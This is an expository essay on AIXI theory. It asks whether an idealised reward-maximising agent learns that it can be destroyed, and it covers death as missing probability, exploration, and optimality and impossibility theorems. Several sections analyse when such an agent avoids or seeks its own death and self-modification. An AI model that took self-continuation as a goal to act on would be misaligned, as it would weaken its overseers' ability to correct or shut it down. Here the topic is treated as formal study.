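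### Several bodies and a destroyed twin

itaibn0 also proposed an agent that is harder to kill. It runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. When one of them is destroyed, the agent stops receiving percepts from that place and can no longer act there. itaibn0 asked whether such an agent would really be irrational about the destruction of all its machines.

Suppose four machines each earn a quarter of an agent's total reward of 0.5 per step. As the agent loses three of them, its reward falls to 0.375, then 0.25, then 0.125. The simplest continuation is that losing the fourth will bring the reward to 0, because a program that treats the last machine differently has to include an exception. The agent lost its own machines, so it doesn't have to recognise that someone else's machine is like its own. The evidence is still indirect in one respect, because after each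 earlier loss another machine was left to receive the percepts.

The commenter lmm accepted that the agent would learn that a city goes dark when its machine there is destroyed, but asked why the agent should care. itaibn0 replied that if losing machines doesn't make the agent's goals harder to achieve, even an agent that fully understands its physical nature has no particular reason to protect them. AIXI's goal is reward, so it cares about the dark city to the extent that it earned reward there. itaibn0 admitted that the argument doesn't cover damage to the cables between the machines. Such damage would split the agent in two, and it is unclear what either half would learn.

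Another commenter, matheist, imagined several AIXItl agents in one room with cameras and mirrors, each able to plug into the others and read their observations and rewards. Matheist thought that after some years, the shortest program for everything an agent had seen might compute that agent's percepts in the same way as its neighbours'. If an anvil then fell on one machine and the others read garbage from it, they would have reason to avoid anvils. In an earlier reply, cromulented had objected that an agent doesn't learn about death from watching a twin die, because its own percepts continue and the twin's destruction is just another one of them.

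Induction can predict an event without an example of that exact event in the data. The plug gives the agent a record of what a crushed machine receives, and the program that explains this record may use the same subroutine for both machines. An exception for the agent's own machine would then depart from a rule that had worked for both. Whether the machines' wires and cameras obey the same physics matters more here than whether the agent can fully count itself among the machines it observes.

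### Learning from partial damage

An agent can also learn from damage to itself if it survives. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, an imaginary defender of AIXI suggests holding a magnet to one of the robot's fuses so that it sees its right arm slow down. The hypothesis that tampering with the hardware is harmful and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict different results for this small test, so the agent can update their odds before anything irreversible happens. Bensinger replied that tampering with memory may also erase the agent's record of the lesson.

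Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on joint AIXI, reported in a comment on the same post that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent that watches its own hand write on paper will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions. Evidence from other machines is also weakest for that part.

Wyeth later proposed a change to AIXI that addresses this problem. AIXI's formula determines what it does after any history that its own choices could produce, but not what it should do after an electrode in its computer has produced an action it didn't choose. One natural extension treats the wrong action as a past move made by someone else. AIXI then continues as well as it can, but learns nothing about its computer from the mistake.

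In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores the record of its actions and uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen in every earlier cycle. If the camera shows the left arm moving in a cycle where the recalculated command was "right", the agent has to attribute the mismatch to the environment. Programs in which a current in the computer changes the robot's movements then gain weight relative to programs in which it doesn't.

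Wyeth proves that this handles corrupted actions correctly. Let $f$ be a computable rule that corrupts the agent's actions, $\mu$ the original environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment that includes the corruption. Then

$$V^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} \;=\; V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side is the expected reward of Wyeth's agent when $f$ corrupts its actions, and the right side is the expected reward of an undamaged AIXI that treats the corruption as part of the world. They are equal, so Wyeth's agent loses no expected reward by having the fault inside its own computer rather than in the world.

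Wyeth uses an informal argument about description length, rather than the theorem, to conclude that the agent will learn that anvils are dangerous. Once a program contains the physics of the outside world, applying the same physics to the computer takes few extra bits. An agent that has seen small disturbances corrupt its actions should therefore expect a crushing blow to corrupt them permanently. Engineers would have to cause these harmless disturbances before giving the agent powerful equipment. The method also needs an intact record of past percepts, so it does not cover damage to that record.

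### Whether a blank future always costs more

Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI would never strongly expect its experience to end. He says that for any program that reproduces everything the agent has observed and then outputs "death" forever, at least one shorter program reproduces the same observations and then continues with more of the same, because switching to an output that has never occurred before takes extra bits.

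Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that AIXI ignores death. A death hypothesis has a probability of 1/3 if it is one bit longer than its only rival, and 1/5 if it is two bits longer. Both are above the 1/6 that deters the agent in the example. Bensinger's argument requires a large difference in length, which "longer than at least one" does not establish.

His argument also treats the future as a string of symbols in which a change needs its own instruction. But many environment programs compute the percepts from a simulated world. If a program computes the camera image from the light that reaches the lens, the image goes black when the anvil crushes the camera, with no instruction to switch to black. The program would need an extra instruction to keep the image bright.

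The defender in the dialogue makes a related point with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which AIXI might well expect to continue 2, 0, 0, 0. Bensinger answers that an agent's experience before it jumps off a cliff is nothing like this, because its past punishments have always stopped and zeros have always eventually been followed by ones. He compares the agent to someone who has been burned and cut while making toast, and who would not conclude that the next attempt will end the universe. This is a fair objection for an agent that has experienced only its own minor injuries. It is weaker for itaibn0's agent, whose reward fell in equal steps, or for one that has watched other machines break.

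Bensinger points out that a program in which the percepts stop needs extra bits for an instruction to halt. Wyeth replied in a comment that a program can also stop producing percepts without such an instruction, by getting stuck in an endless loop. The probability of this eventually approaches zero, but Wyeth saw no reason why it couldn't be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. For instance, a simulation might search for the camera before each new percept and never find it once the camera is gone.

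### The choice of universal machine

All these bit counts depend on the universal machine that defines description length. Switching machines changes the length of a hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This limit makes the choice of machine unimportant for many results about long-run prediction. The choice can still matter here, because a translator can easily be hundreds of bits long and the tolerance in the example is only 2.3 bits.

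Evidence can make up for some of this difference. If a universal machine makes the law that blows disable machines 100 bits longer, and listing each unexplained breakdown takes four bits, then about 25 more breakdowns make up for it. But observing other machines cannot distinguish the general law from one that exempts the agent. If the universal machine makes the law with the exemption five bits shorter than the general law, the probability AIXI assigns to harm can never rise above 3 per cent, and it drops the anvil however many warnings it has had. The opposite bias can make an agent too cautious to try anything new.

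### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the end of percepts a precise meaning. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the probability missing from an environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(h\,a) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h\,a)$$

They interpret $L_\nu$ as the probability that the agent dies in that cycle. An agent maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so if no percept arrives, it cannot choose an action and the interaction stops. The definition is general because, for any pattern of death probabilities, some environment has exactly those shortfalls.

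Death could also mean a trap that returns the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the reward in the trap is 0. For any environment with missing probability, they build a second one that sends a special "death" percept with the missing probability, then repeats it for ever with a reward of 0. The added futures contribute nothing to the expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments. AIXI therefore acts as if death has a reward of 0, although its definition contains neither that number nor an explicit concept of death.

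Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues show this first for an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any act that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other act has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal act whenever one is available, because 0 is then the highest value it can get.

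This is unusual, since adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. In the example with the 1/6 threshold, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the safe course worth −0.5 per step and the act, if harmless, worth −0.4. If the harm is missing probability, its value is still 0, so the act is now better than the safe course under both hypotheses and the agent takes it at any value of $p$. If the harm is an explicit state whose reward also falls by 1, the threshold stays at 1/6.

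Adding a constant to every reward, while leaving death at 0, makes the agent more cautious. If the constant is 1, the safe action's reward is 1.5 and the risky action's is 1.6, and AIXI refrains from the risky action once $p$ is above 1/16. If the odds of harm were 1 to 1,024 and the risky reward were still 0.1 higher, the safe reward would have to exceed 102.4 per step to deter AIXI.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that seeks its own death would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard.

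### How belief in survival changes over time

AIXI doesn't know the true environment $\mu$ and has to estimate its risk of death from experience. Martin and colleagues compare $\mu$ with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, a version rescaled so that the probabilities of the next percept add up to one. The two agree on the relative chances of different percepts, but in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ the agent cannot die. Each time AIXI survives a cycle in which the true risk of death was $L_t$, the odds change as follows:

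$$\frac{w_t(\mu)}{w_t(\mu_{\text{norm}})} \;=\; (1 - L_t)\,\frac{w_{t-1}(\mu)}{w_{t-1}(\mu_{\text{norm}})}$$

The odds of the true, risky environment can therefore only fall or stay the same. If the risk of death is 10 per cent per cycle and the two hypotheses start with equal weight, surviving 50 cycles reduces the odds of the risky one to about 1 to 194. Only about one agent in 194 would live that long, and each survivor would be almost certain there had never been any danger. The only evidence that could favour the risky hypothesis is the agent's death, which the agent can't learn from.

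Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the sequence of actions it takes, whatever the true risk. The proof depends on the Solomonoff prior and does not extend to every agent that learns from a mixture of environments.

AIXI need not conclude that it would survive every possible act. In the cliff example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping, is always fatal. An agent that always takes the safe action faces no risk, so $L_t$ is 0 in every cycle and the odds between the two environments never change. This protects the agent, because a long safe life does not weaken its belief that the cliff is deadly. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI will never jump, but their theorem about avoiding death covers only an agent that already knows about the cliff. An AIXI that starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 that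 the cliff is deadly, and expects a better reward at the bottom, would jump.

An agent that takes small risks itself grows more confident each time it survives, but it can't observe a failure that stops it from working. It can avoid this survivorship bias by watching other machines take the same risks, because their breakdowns enter its history.

One of the anonymous AIXI specialists estimated in 2014 that, before AIXI has any experience, its prior probability of dying at time $t$ is about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $t$. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits to describe, so the estimated probability of dying at such a time is roughly one in a million. A round number such as $2^{20}$ has a shorter program and so a higher probability, although the agent's hardware is no more likely to fail then.

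The specialist thought that suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that someone should try to prove or disprove this. The theorems of Martin and colleagues do neither. Their limit of zero applies to an agent that keeps living, whereas the conjecture allows for a high probability at one moment, just before a particular act. In the example with the crates, the probability stops rising at 97 per cent because the exception for the agent's own computer takes only five bits to specify. If it took ten, the probability would reach 99.9 per cent. For the probability to approach 1 in such a case, further experience would have to keep increasing the number of bits needed to specify the exception.

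## What the optimality proofs assume

V_V wrote that AIXI, like most reinforcement learning methods, is provably optimal only in ergodic environments. Whether this is right depends on what "optimal" means. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists eight possible meanings for agents of this kind, and the assumptions needed to prove AIXI and its relatives optimal depend on the meaning. Some of the proofs hold in any computable environment, including one with an anvil.

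### Guarantees that need no ergodicity

By definition, AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the Solomonoff mixture, so no other agent can do better by that measure. This property is called Bayes-optimality. Hutter compares AIXI to a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates, treats every rate as equally likely, and maximises the expected winnings. Statisticians widely regard the exact solution to this problem as optimal, and Hutter thinks AIXI can be called optimal in the same sense.

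However, this optimality is measured against the agent's own prior. In the earlier example, the safe course earns 0.5 per step, the untried act earns 0.6 if it is harmless, and the odds that it disables the agent are 1 to 1,024. AIXI tries the act, and this choice is Bayes-optimal even if the act disables the agent.

In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, expressed the property as a trade-off. If a rival policy does better than the Bayes-optimal one in some environments, it does worse in others, and its losses, weighted by the prior, are at least as large as its gains. A rival that refuses the untried act loses 0.1 per step in the harmless world. That world has 1,024 times the weight of the deadly one, so the rival could gain up to 102.4 per step in the deadly world without contradicting the theorem. It actually gains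 0.5. (AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy beats it somewhere without losing to it elsewhere, but so is every other policy.)

The accuracy of AIXI's predictions doesn't depend on ergodicity either. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a proof of the following bound for a computable true environment $\mu$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{e_k} \big(\mu(e_k \mid h_k a_k) - \xi(e_k \mid h_k a_k)\big)^2\right] \;\le\; K(\mu)\,\ln 2$$

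Here $h_k$ is the history before cycle $k$. The left side adds up the squared errors of the mixture's predictions over $n$ cycles, and the bound holds for every $n$ and every sequence of actions. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, the total cannot exceed 693. In a deterministic environment, each cycle in which the mixture gives the true percept a probability below one half adds at least 0.25 to the total. There can therefore be at most 2,772 such cycles, however long the agent runs.

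The sum has one term per cycle, which concerns only the action the agent took. If the agent in the workshop has worked for a million cycles, every term is about what happens when it works. The mixture's predictions about the anvil may be completely wrong without adding anything to the sum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes this as learning "on policy", meaning that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not of actions it doesn't take.

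If the agent does drop the anvil, that cycle enters the sum, but the bound still allows the prediction for it to be wrong. A weather forecaster can make 2,772 mistakes and still be right from then on, but a single mistake can destroy an agent. Hutter notes that the convergence of AIXI's predictions does not establish that its behaviour converges to that of an agent that knows $\mu$. The description length of $\mu$ is enough to bound prediction losses, but he found no useful bound on an agent's reward that depends on description length alone.

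### The self-optimising theorem

The guarantee V_V had in mind concerns reward. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best achievable in each of them. Hutter proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is self-optimising too. The only other conditions are that the class is finite or countable and contains the true environment, and that the mixture gives every member a positive weight.

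The proof is short. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the highest expected total reward in environment $\nu$, $V^{\xi}_\nu$ the reward of the Bayes-optimal policy there, and $V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu$ the reward of some self-optimising policy $\tilde\pi$. Then

$$w_\mu \big(V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V^*_\nu - V^{\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big)$$

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The second holds because no policy has a higher weighted reward than the Bayes-optimal one. Dividing by $w_\mu$ shows that the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most $1/w_\mu$ times the weighted shortfall of $\tilde\pi$. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-10}$ and $\tilde\pi$ falls short by 0.00001 per cycle, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most about 0.01.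 As the agent's life gets longer, the per-cycle shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ approaches zero while the factor stays at 1,024, so the bound also approaches zero.

For a true environment of 1,000 bits, the factor is about $10^{301}$, so the guarantee is useless over any realistic lifetime. It also holds only if some policy $\tilde\pi$ does well throughout the class.

### Conditions on the horizon

In this first version, the agent has a fixed last cycle $m$, as in the AIXI formula, and each $m$ has its own policy. The theorem therefore compares agents with longer and longer lifetimes, rather than describing one agent that improves with age. Hutter considered this a weakness.

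His second version has no fixed end and discounts rewards instead. The reward in cycle $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite sum. The agent's value at cycle $k$ is the weighted average of its rewards from then on, given its history so far. If some sequence of policies makes this value converge to the best possible value in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too, with probability 1.

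For ergodic environments, Hutter's proof that such a sequence exists requires the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to approach 1, which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. The weights $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$ meet this condition. At cycle 1,000, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 cycles, and at cycle 1,000,000, in the next million. The more common geometric discount, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, does not meet it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, half the remaining weight always lies in the next 69 cycles. If the agent needs 200 cycles to explore a distant room, those cycles hold 87 per cent of the remaining weight, so exploring may never be worthwhile. With a growing horizon, the same 200 cycles eventually hold a negligible share of it.

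### Why ergodic decision processes qualify

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hutter calls an MDP with finitely many states ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This is weaker than the common requirement that every policy do so.

Such environments allow self-optimising policies because the average reward lost to a mistake shrinks over time, as with the cycles wasted in the corridor. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can undo any mistake within $D$ steps. One mistake then loses the agent at most $D$ in total, or $D/t$ per step averaged over $t$ steps. With $D = 50$ and $t = 10{,}000$, that is at most 0.005, whereas the average loss from a trap that takes away 1 per step stays at 1.

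| Steps lived | Average cost of one mistake, undone in 50 steps | Average cost of 100 such mistakes | Average cost of a trap entered at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 | 1 |

A learner can even go on making mistakes for ever, as long as their number grows more slowly than its age.

Hutter's proof uses a simple learner of this kind. It acts at random for the first $k_0$ cycles, estimates the probability of each transition between states, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. Over $m$ cycles, exploration reduces the average reward per cycle by at most about $k_0/m$, and errors in the estimates reduce it by about $1/\sqrt{k_0}$. Choosing $k_0 = m^{2/3}$ makes the two losses about equal. An agent that runs for a million cycles would explore for 10,000, and each loss would be about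 0.01, apart from constant factors that depend on the environment.

Ergodicity matters in the exploration phase because wherever its random actions have taken the agent, it can still reach every other state and collect data there. In the workshop with the anvil, the same learner would almost certainly destroy itself. If it has only a 1 in 100 chance of dropping the anvil in each random cycle, its chance of surviving 10,000 cycles is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) treats it as well known that agents designed to learn efficiently in ergodic MDPs fall into traps when there are any.

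### Why the class of all computable environments does not

Two environments are enough to rule out a policy that is self-optimising in all computable environments. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, choosing 0 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and choosing 1 gives a reward of 0 in every cycle. The other environment reverses these rewards. Choosing 0 therefore gives an average reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, while tossing a coin gives an expected average of one half in both. No policy's average reward approaches 1 in both. Both environments are computable, so they belong to AIXI's class, and adding more environments to the class cannot make a self-optimising policy possible.

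The discounted version of the theorem does apply to HeavenHell, but it offers no protection. From the second cycle on, all actions earn the same reward, so every policy is doing as well as it can from where it is. This includes a policy that has just condemned itself to a reward of 0. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about asymptotic optimality, a standard that an agent can meet by jumping into a trap. (Over all computable environments, AIXI fails to meet even that standard.)

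No learner can succeed in both HeavenHell environments, because a different action is fatal in each and nothing in the agent's history can show which one before it acts. A trap alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose a class contains workshops with different layouts, and dropping the anvil destroys the agent in all of them. A policy that explores in every way except dropping the anvil is self-optimising for this class, so the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over the class is self-optimising too, even though none of the workshops is ergodic.

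Prediction problems are another exception that Hutter mentions. A sequence of percepts may never return to an earlier state, but the agent's guesses don't affect what comes next, so a wrong guess loses the agent only that one reward. Ergodicity is therefore sufficient for the guarantee, given the right horizon, but not necessary.

The theorem for ergodic MDPs also does not directly cover AIXI, because its proof assumes an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic MDPs. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so it may expect traps where there are none. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* finds that, without further assumptions about the universal machine, one cannot say that AIXI succeeds in every ergodic MDP. With some universal machines, AIXI could stay forever in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle because it wrongly expects a trap in the next room, where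 the reward is 1.

### The theorem for a program that runs

Veness and colleagues applied the self-optimising theorem to an agent related to their computable approximation of AIXI. The agent's hypotheses are stationary $n$-Markov environments, in which the next percept's probabilities depend only on the last $n$ cycles and the present action, by a rule that does not change over time. The researchers call such an environment ergodic if some policy makes every possible stretch of $n$ cycles occur infinitely often. The anvil breaks this condition because a wrecked machine can never again have $n$ normal working cycles in a row.

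Theorem 3 of Veness and colleagues shows that an agent is self-optimising if it plans to the end of its life with a mixture over a countable set of stationary, ergodic $n$-Markov environments. The proof treats each stretch of $n$ cycles as one state, which turns the environment into a finite ergodic MDP, and then uses Hutter's results. Veness and colleagues explain the restriction much as V_V did, remarking that in these environments the agent can recover from any mistake.

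The same paper has a theorem about prediction that does not require ergodicity. For any fixed policy, the squared error in the agent's estimates of its future reward, summed over $b$ cycles, grows only about as fast as $\log b$, so the average squared error goes to zero. The agent can therefore learn how well a policy is doing, but the proof that it learns to choose the best policy does require ergodicity.

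Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous for the program they built, because its mixture is over uncountably many models. The program also plans only a fixed number of cycles ahead and sometimes needs a separate rule to explore, whereas the agent in the theorem plans over its whole lifetime.

### Recoverability

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) replaces ergodicity with a condition closer to what the proof requires. Its agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again, rather than averaging over its hypotheses.

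They measure its success by regret, the difference between the total reward that the best policy would have collected over $m$ cycles and what the agent collected. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per cycle goes to zero. An agent caught in a trap loses a fixed amount per cycle, which makes its regret linear. To exclude this, they assume that the environment is recoverable:

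$$\sup_{\pi} \left|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\!\big[V^*(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] \right| \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

One agent follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the start. Another follows the worst possible policy $\pi$ until cycle $t$, then switches to $\pi^*$. The best discounted value available after the history $h_t$ is $V^*(h_t)$. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two agents' expected values of $V^*(h_t)$ vanishes as $t$ grows.

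In the toy environment without the anvil, the worst policy leaves the agent in the corridor, one cycle away from the workshop. How much value the agent loses depends on the discount. With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which Leike and colleagues give as an example, it loses about 0.005 of its remaining value at cycle 10,000 and 0.0005 at cycle 1,000,000. With a geometric discount of 0.99, the loss is always 0.01, so even an environment with an open door fails the condition. If the anvil is in the workshop, the worst policy leaves the agent in the wreck, and the loss is 1 under any discount.

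The upgrade from the introduction is recoverable even though the agent can never undo it, because an agent that has wasted time in the corridor can still walk to the workshop and take the upgrade. Recoverability requires only that the agent can still do well, while ergodicity requires that it can return to earlier states.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of a countable class if the discount weights stay positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, as it does with $1/k^2$, the agent might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

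Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose that one act gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0.4 in every later cycle, while the alternative gives a steady 0.6. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, the act's weighted average reward is 0.7, so the agent takes it and then gets 0.2 less per cycle forever. The agent makes this mistake because it is short-sighted, so more learning would not prevent it.

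The theorem also holds for any policy that is asymptotically optimal on average in the given environment. AIXI doesn't have this property in general, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about it.

### How V_V's statement should be corrected

V_V's statement is too broad if "optimal" includes Bayes-optimality or accurate prediction along the agent's own path, since both hold even when the environment contains an anvil that could destroy the agent. For average reward, the condition is that a single policy can succeed in every environment the agent considers possible. Ergodicity is one way to meet this condition, but a class of environments with traps can also meet it if the same actions avoid the traps in all of them.

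The optimality proofs concern agents whose hypotheses are all ergodic. AIXI with the full Solomonoff prior has no such guarantee, even in an environment where every mistake can be undone. The statement is therefore also too generous in suggesting that AIXI would be provably optimal in an ergodic environment.

V_V was right that irreversible mistakes prevent any of these proofs from guaranteeing AIXI a good average reward when an untried self-modification might be fatal. The proofs don't determine whether AIXI will make such a mistake, which depends on its prior and on the evidence it happens to see.

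## Theorems on what no learner can do

Mennen's remark that no agent performs optimally in every non-ergodic environment has a short proof, which extends the HeavenHell example. An agent stands in a hall with two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 0 in every later cycle and the right door to a reward of 1. In the other world, the doors are swapped. The agent can also stay in the hall, which looks the same in both worlds and gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle.

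Until the agent opens a door, it has the same history in both worlds, so any policy behaves identically in both. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that it eventually opens the left or the right door, and $p_0$ the probability that it waits for ever. These three add up to 1. Waiting for ever is also a permanent loss, though a smaller one, because the agent could have had 1 per cycle. The chance of a permanent loss is therefore $p_L + p_0$ in the world where the left door is the trap and $p_R + p_0$ in the other, and

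$$(p_L + p_0) + (p_R + p_0) \;=\; 1 + p_0 \;\ge\; 1$$

At least one of the two chances must be one half or more, so no policy has a lower worst case than tossing a coin, which gives exactly one half in both worlds. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learns or how much computing power it has, so it applies to a person as much as to AIXI.

If only one of ten doors is good, the bound is much worse. The agent's chances of success in the ten possible worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it has at least a 90 per cent chance of losing permanently. Blind self-modification is closer to this case because it usually does harm.

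### Why AIXI stops exploring

These bounds concern a single irreversible choice. A weaker demand is that the agent should eventually do as well as it can from wherever its choices have taken it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this standard. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best discounted value available in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value of the agent's policy $\pi$ after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

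$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \;\to\; 0$$

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this difference over the agent's life goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up goes to zero.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and returned to the subject in a 2013 paper. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step in the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. An action it no longer tries could then start to yield a high reward without AIXI ever finding out. The result surprised Lattimore and Hutter because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

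*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* has an example small enough to calculate. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 either pays 0 forever or pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to action 1 paying 0 forever and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each switching step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are weighted averages of future rewards.

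At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. If it does, the agent earns 1 from then on. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. Trying action 1 once is therefore worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;=\; 0.5875$$

This is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the best policy explores at some point. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it has ruled out every switch up to that step. The "for ever" hypothesis now has a probability of 102/103. Even if any switching hypothesis that turns out to be true is credited with the maximum value of 1, another attempt is worth at most

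$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \;\approx\; 0.455$$

The agent never tries action 1 again. If the switch comes at step 1,000, the agent earns 0.5 per step from then on when it could have earned 1, so it fails even the weak standard.

By the same calculation, a failed attempt at step 8 or later is enough to end exploration. A higher discount factor delays this but doesn't prevent it. With a factor of 0.999, a failure at step 998 or later is enough.

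The agent loses half a unit of reward when an attempt fails, so nothing in this example is dangerous. If action 1 were a harmless self-modification that started working only after an engineer installed a missing part, AIXI could miss it in the same way.

### Environments that defeat whole classes of policies

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any policy could meet their standards. Considering only deterministic computable environments, they proved three negative results. In each proof, they started with one environment and built a second that the policy cannot distinguish from it.

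The proof for the strong standard uses two environments. In the first, choosing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and choosing "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for stretches that cover a quarter of its remaining discount weight (29 steps with a discount factor of 0.99), because its value at the start of such a stretch is at most 3/8, while always choosing "up" would give 0.5. Let $T$ be a time after which the policy has no such stretches. The second environment is the same, except that a stretch of "down" of that length after time $T$ raises the reward for every later "down" to 1. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or less, while an agent that always chose "down" would have a value of at least 0.75.

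In the case of self-modification, "down" might mean that the agent spends time rewriting its own code, which yields no reward until the new version is finished. An agent that has given up on long projects with no reward along the way cannot distinguish a world where rewriting never yields a reward from one where it would have done so after 29 steps.

The proof requires a deterministic policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided the result with an agent that explores at random. If an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the probabilities add up to infinity, so it never stops exploring. There is then no time $T$ after which exploration has ended, which the proof needs to build the second environment. The agent's expected value can still approach the best possible, because at any late step it is unlikely to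 be about to explore.

Their agent, Inq, plans "expeditions" of every length $m$, each chosen to change its beliefs about the environment as much as possible. In each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability of at most $1/(m^2(m+1))$, and with a lower one if it expects to learn little. For an expedition of three steps the limit is 1 in 36 per step, so the agent deliberately sees it through at most about once in 47,000 opportunities. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon does not keep growing as it ages. (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, four years earlier, had listed the strong standard as impossible.)

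Lattimore and Hutter's second result is that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard. Their proof uses an environment that predicts the policy's next action by running a copy of it, rather like Omega in Soares's games, and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy therefore gets 0 in every cycle, though it could have got 1. AIXItl is a computable deterministic policy, so there is an environment of this kind for it. Lattimore and Hutter note that such an environment is about as complex as the policy itself and is a problem mainly if the world is hostile. They add that it might also arise if the environment contained another learning agent.

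The third result is that no policy, computable or not, meets the weak standard with the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, although these weights satisfy Hutter's horizon condition for ergodic environments. They make an agent look further ahead as it ages, because half of the remaining weight at age $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps. "Up" again gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" a little less, but choosing "down" at every step from $t$ to $2t$ might unlock a reward of 1. To rule this out, an agent that has run for a million steps must explore for another million. If it keeps exploring in this way, its average value keeps dropping by a fixed amount, but if it stops, it can miss the unlocked reward.

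Lattimore and Hutter give a policy that succeeds with geometric discounting. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $n$ it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log n$ steps. It starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps, but it keeps starting them forever, and their growing length lets it discover rewards that require several actions in a row. The self-optimising theorem does not extend this success to AIXI, because the theorem requires a policy that does well after every possible history, and this policy does well only after histories in which it has done its own exploring.

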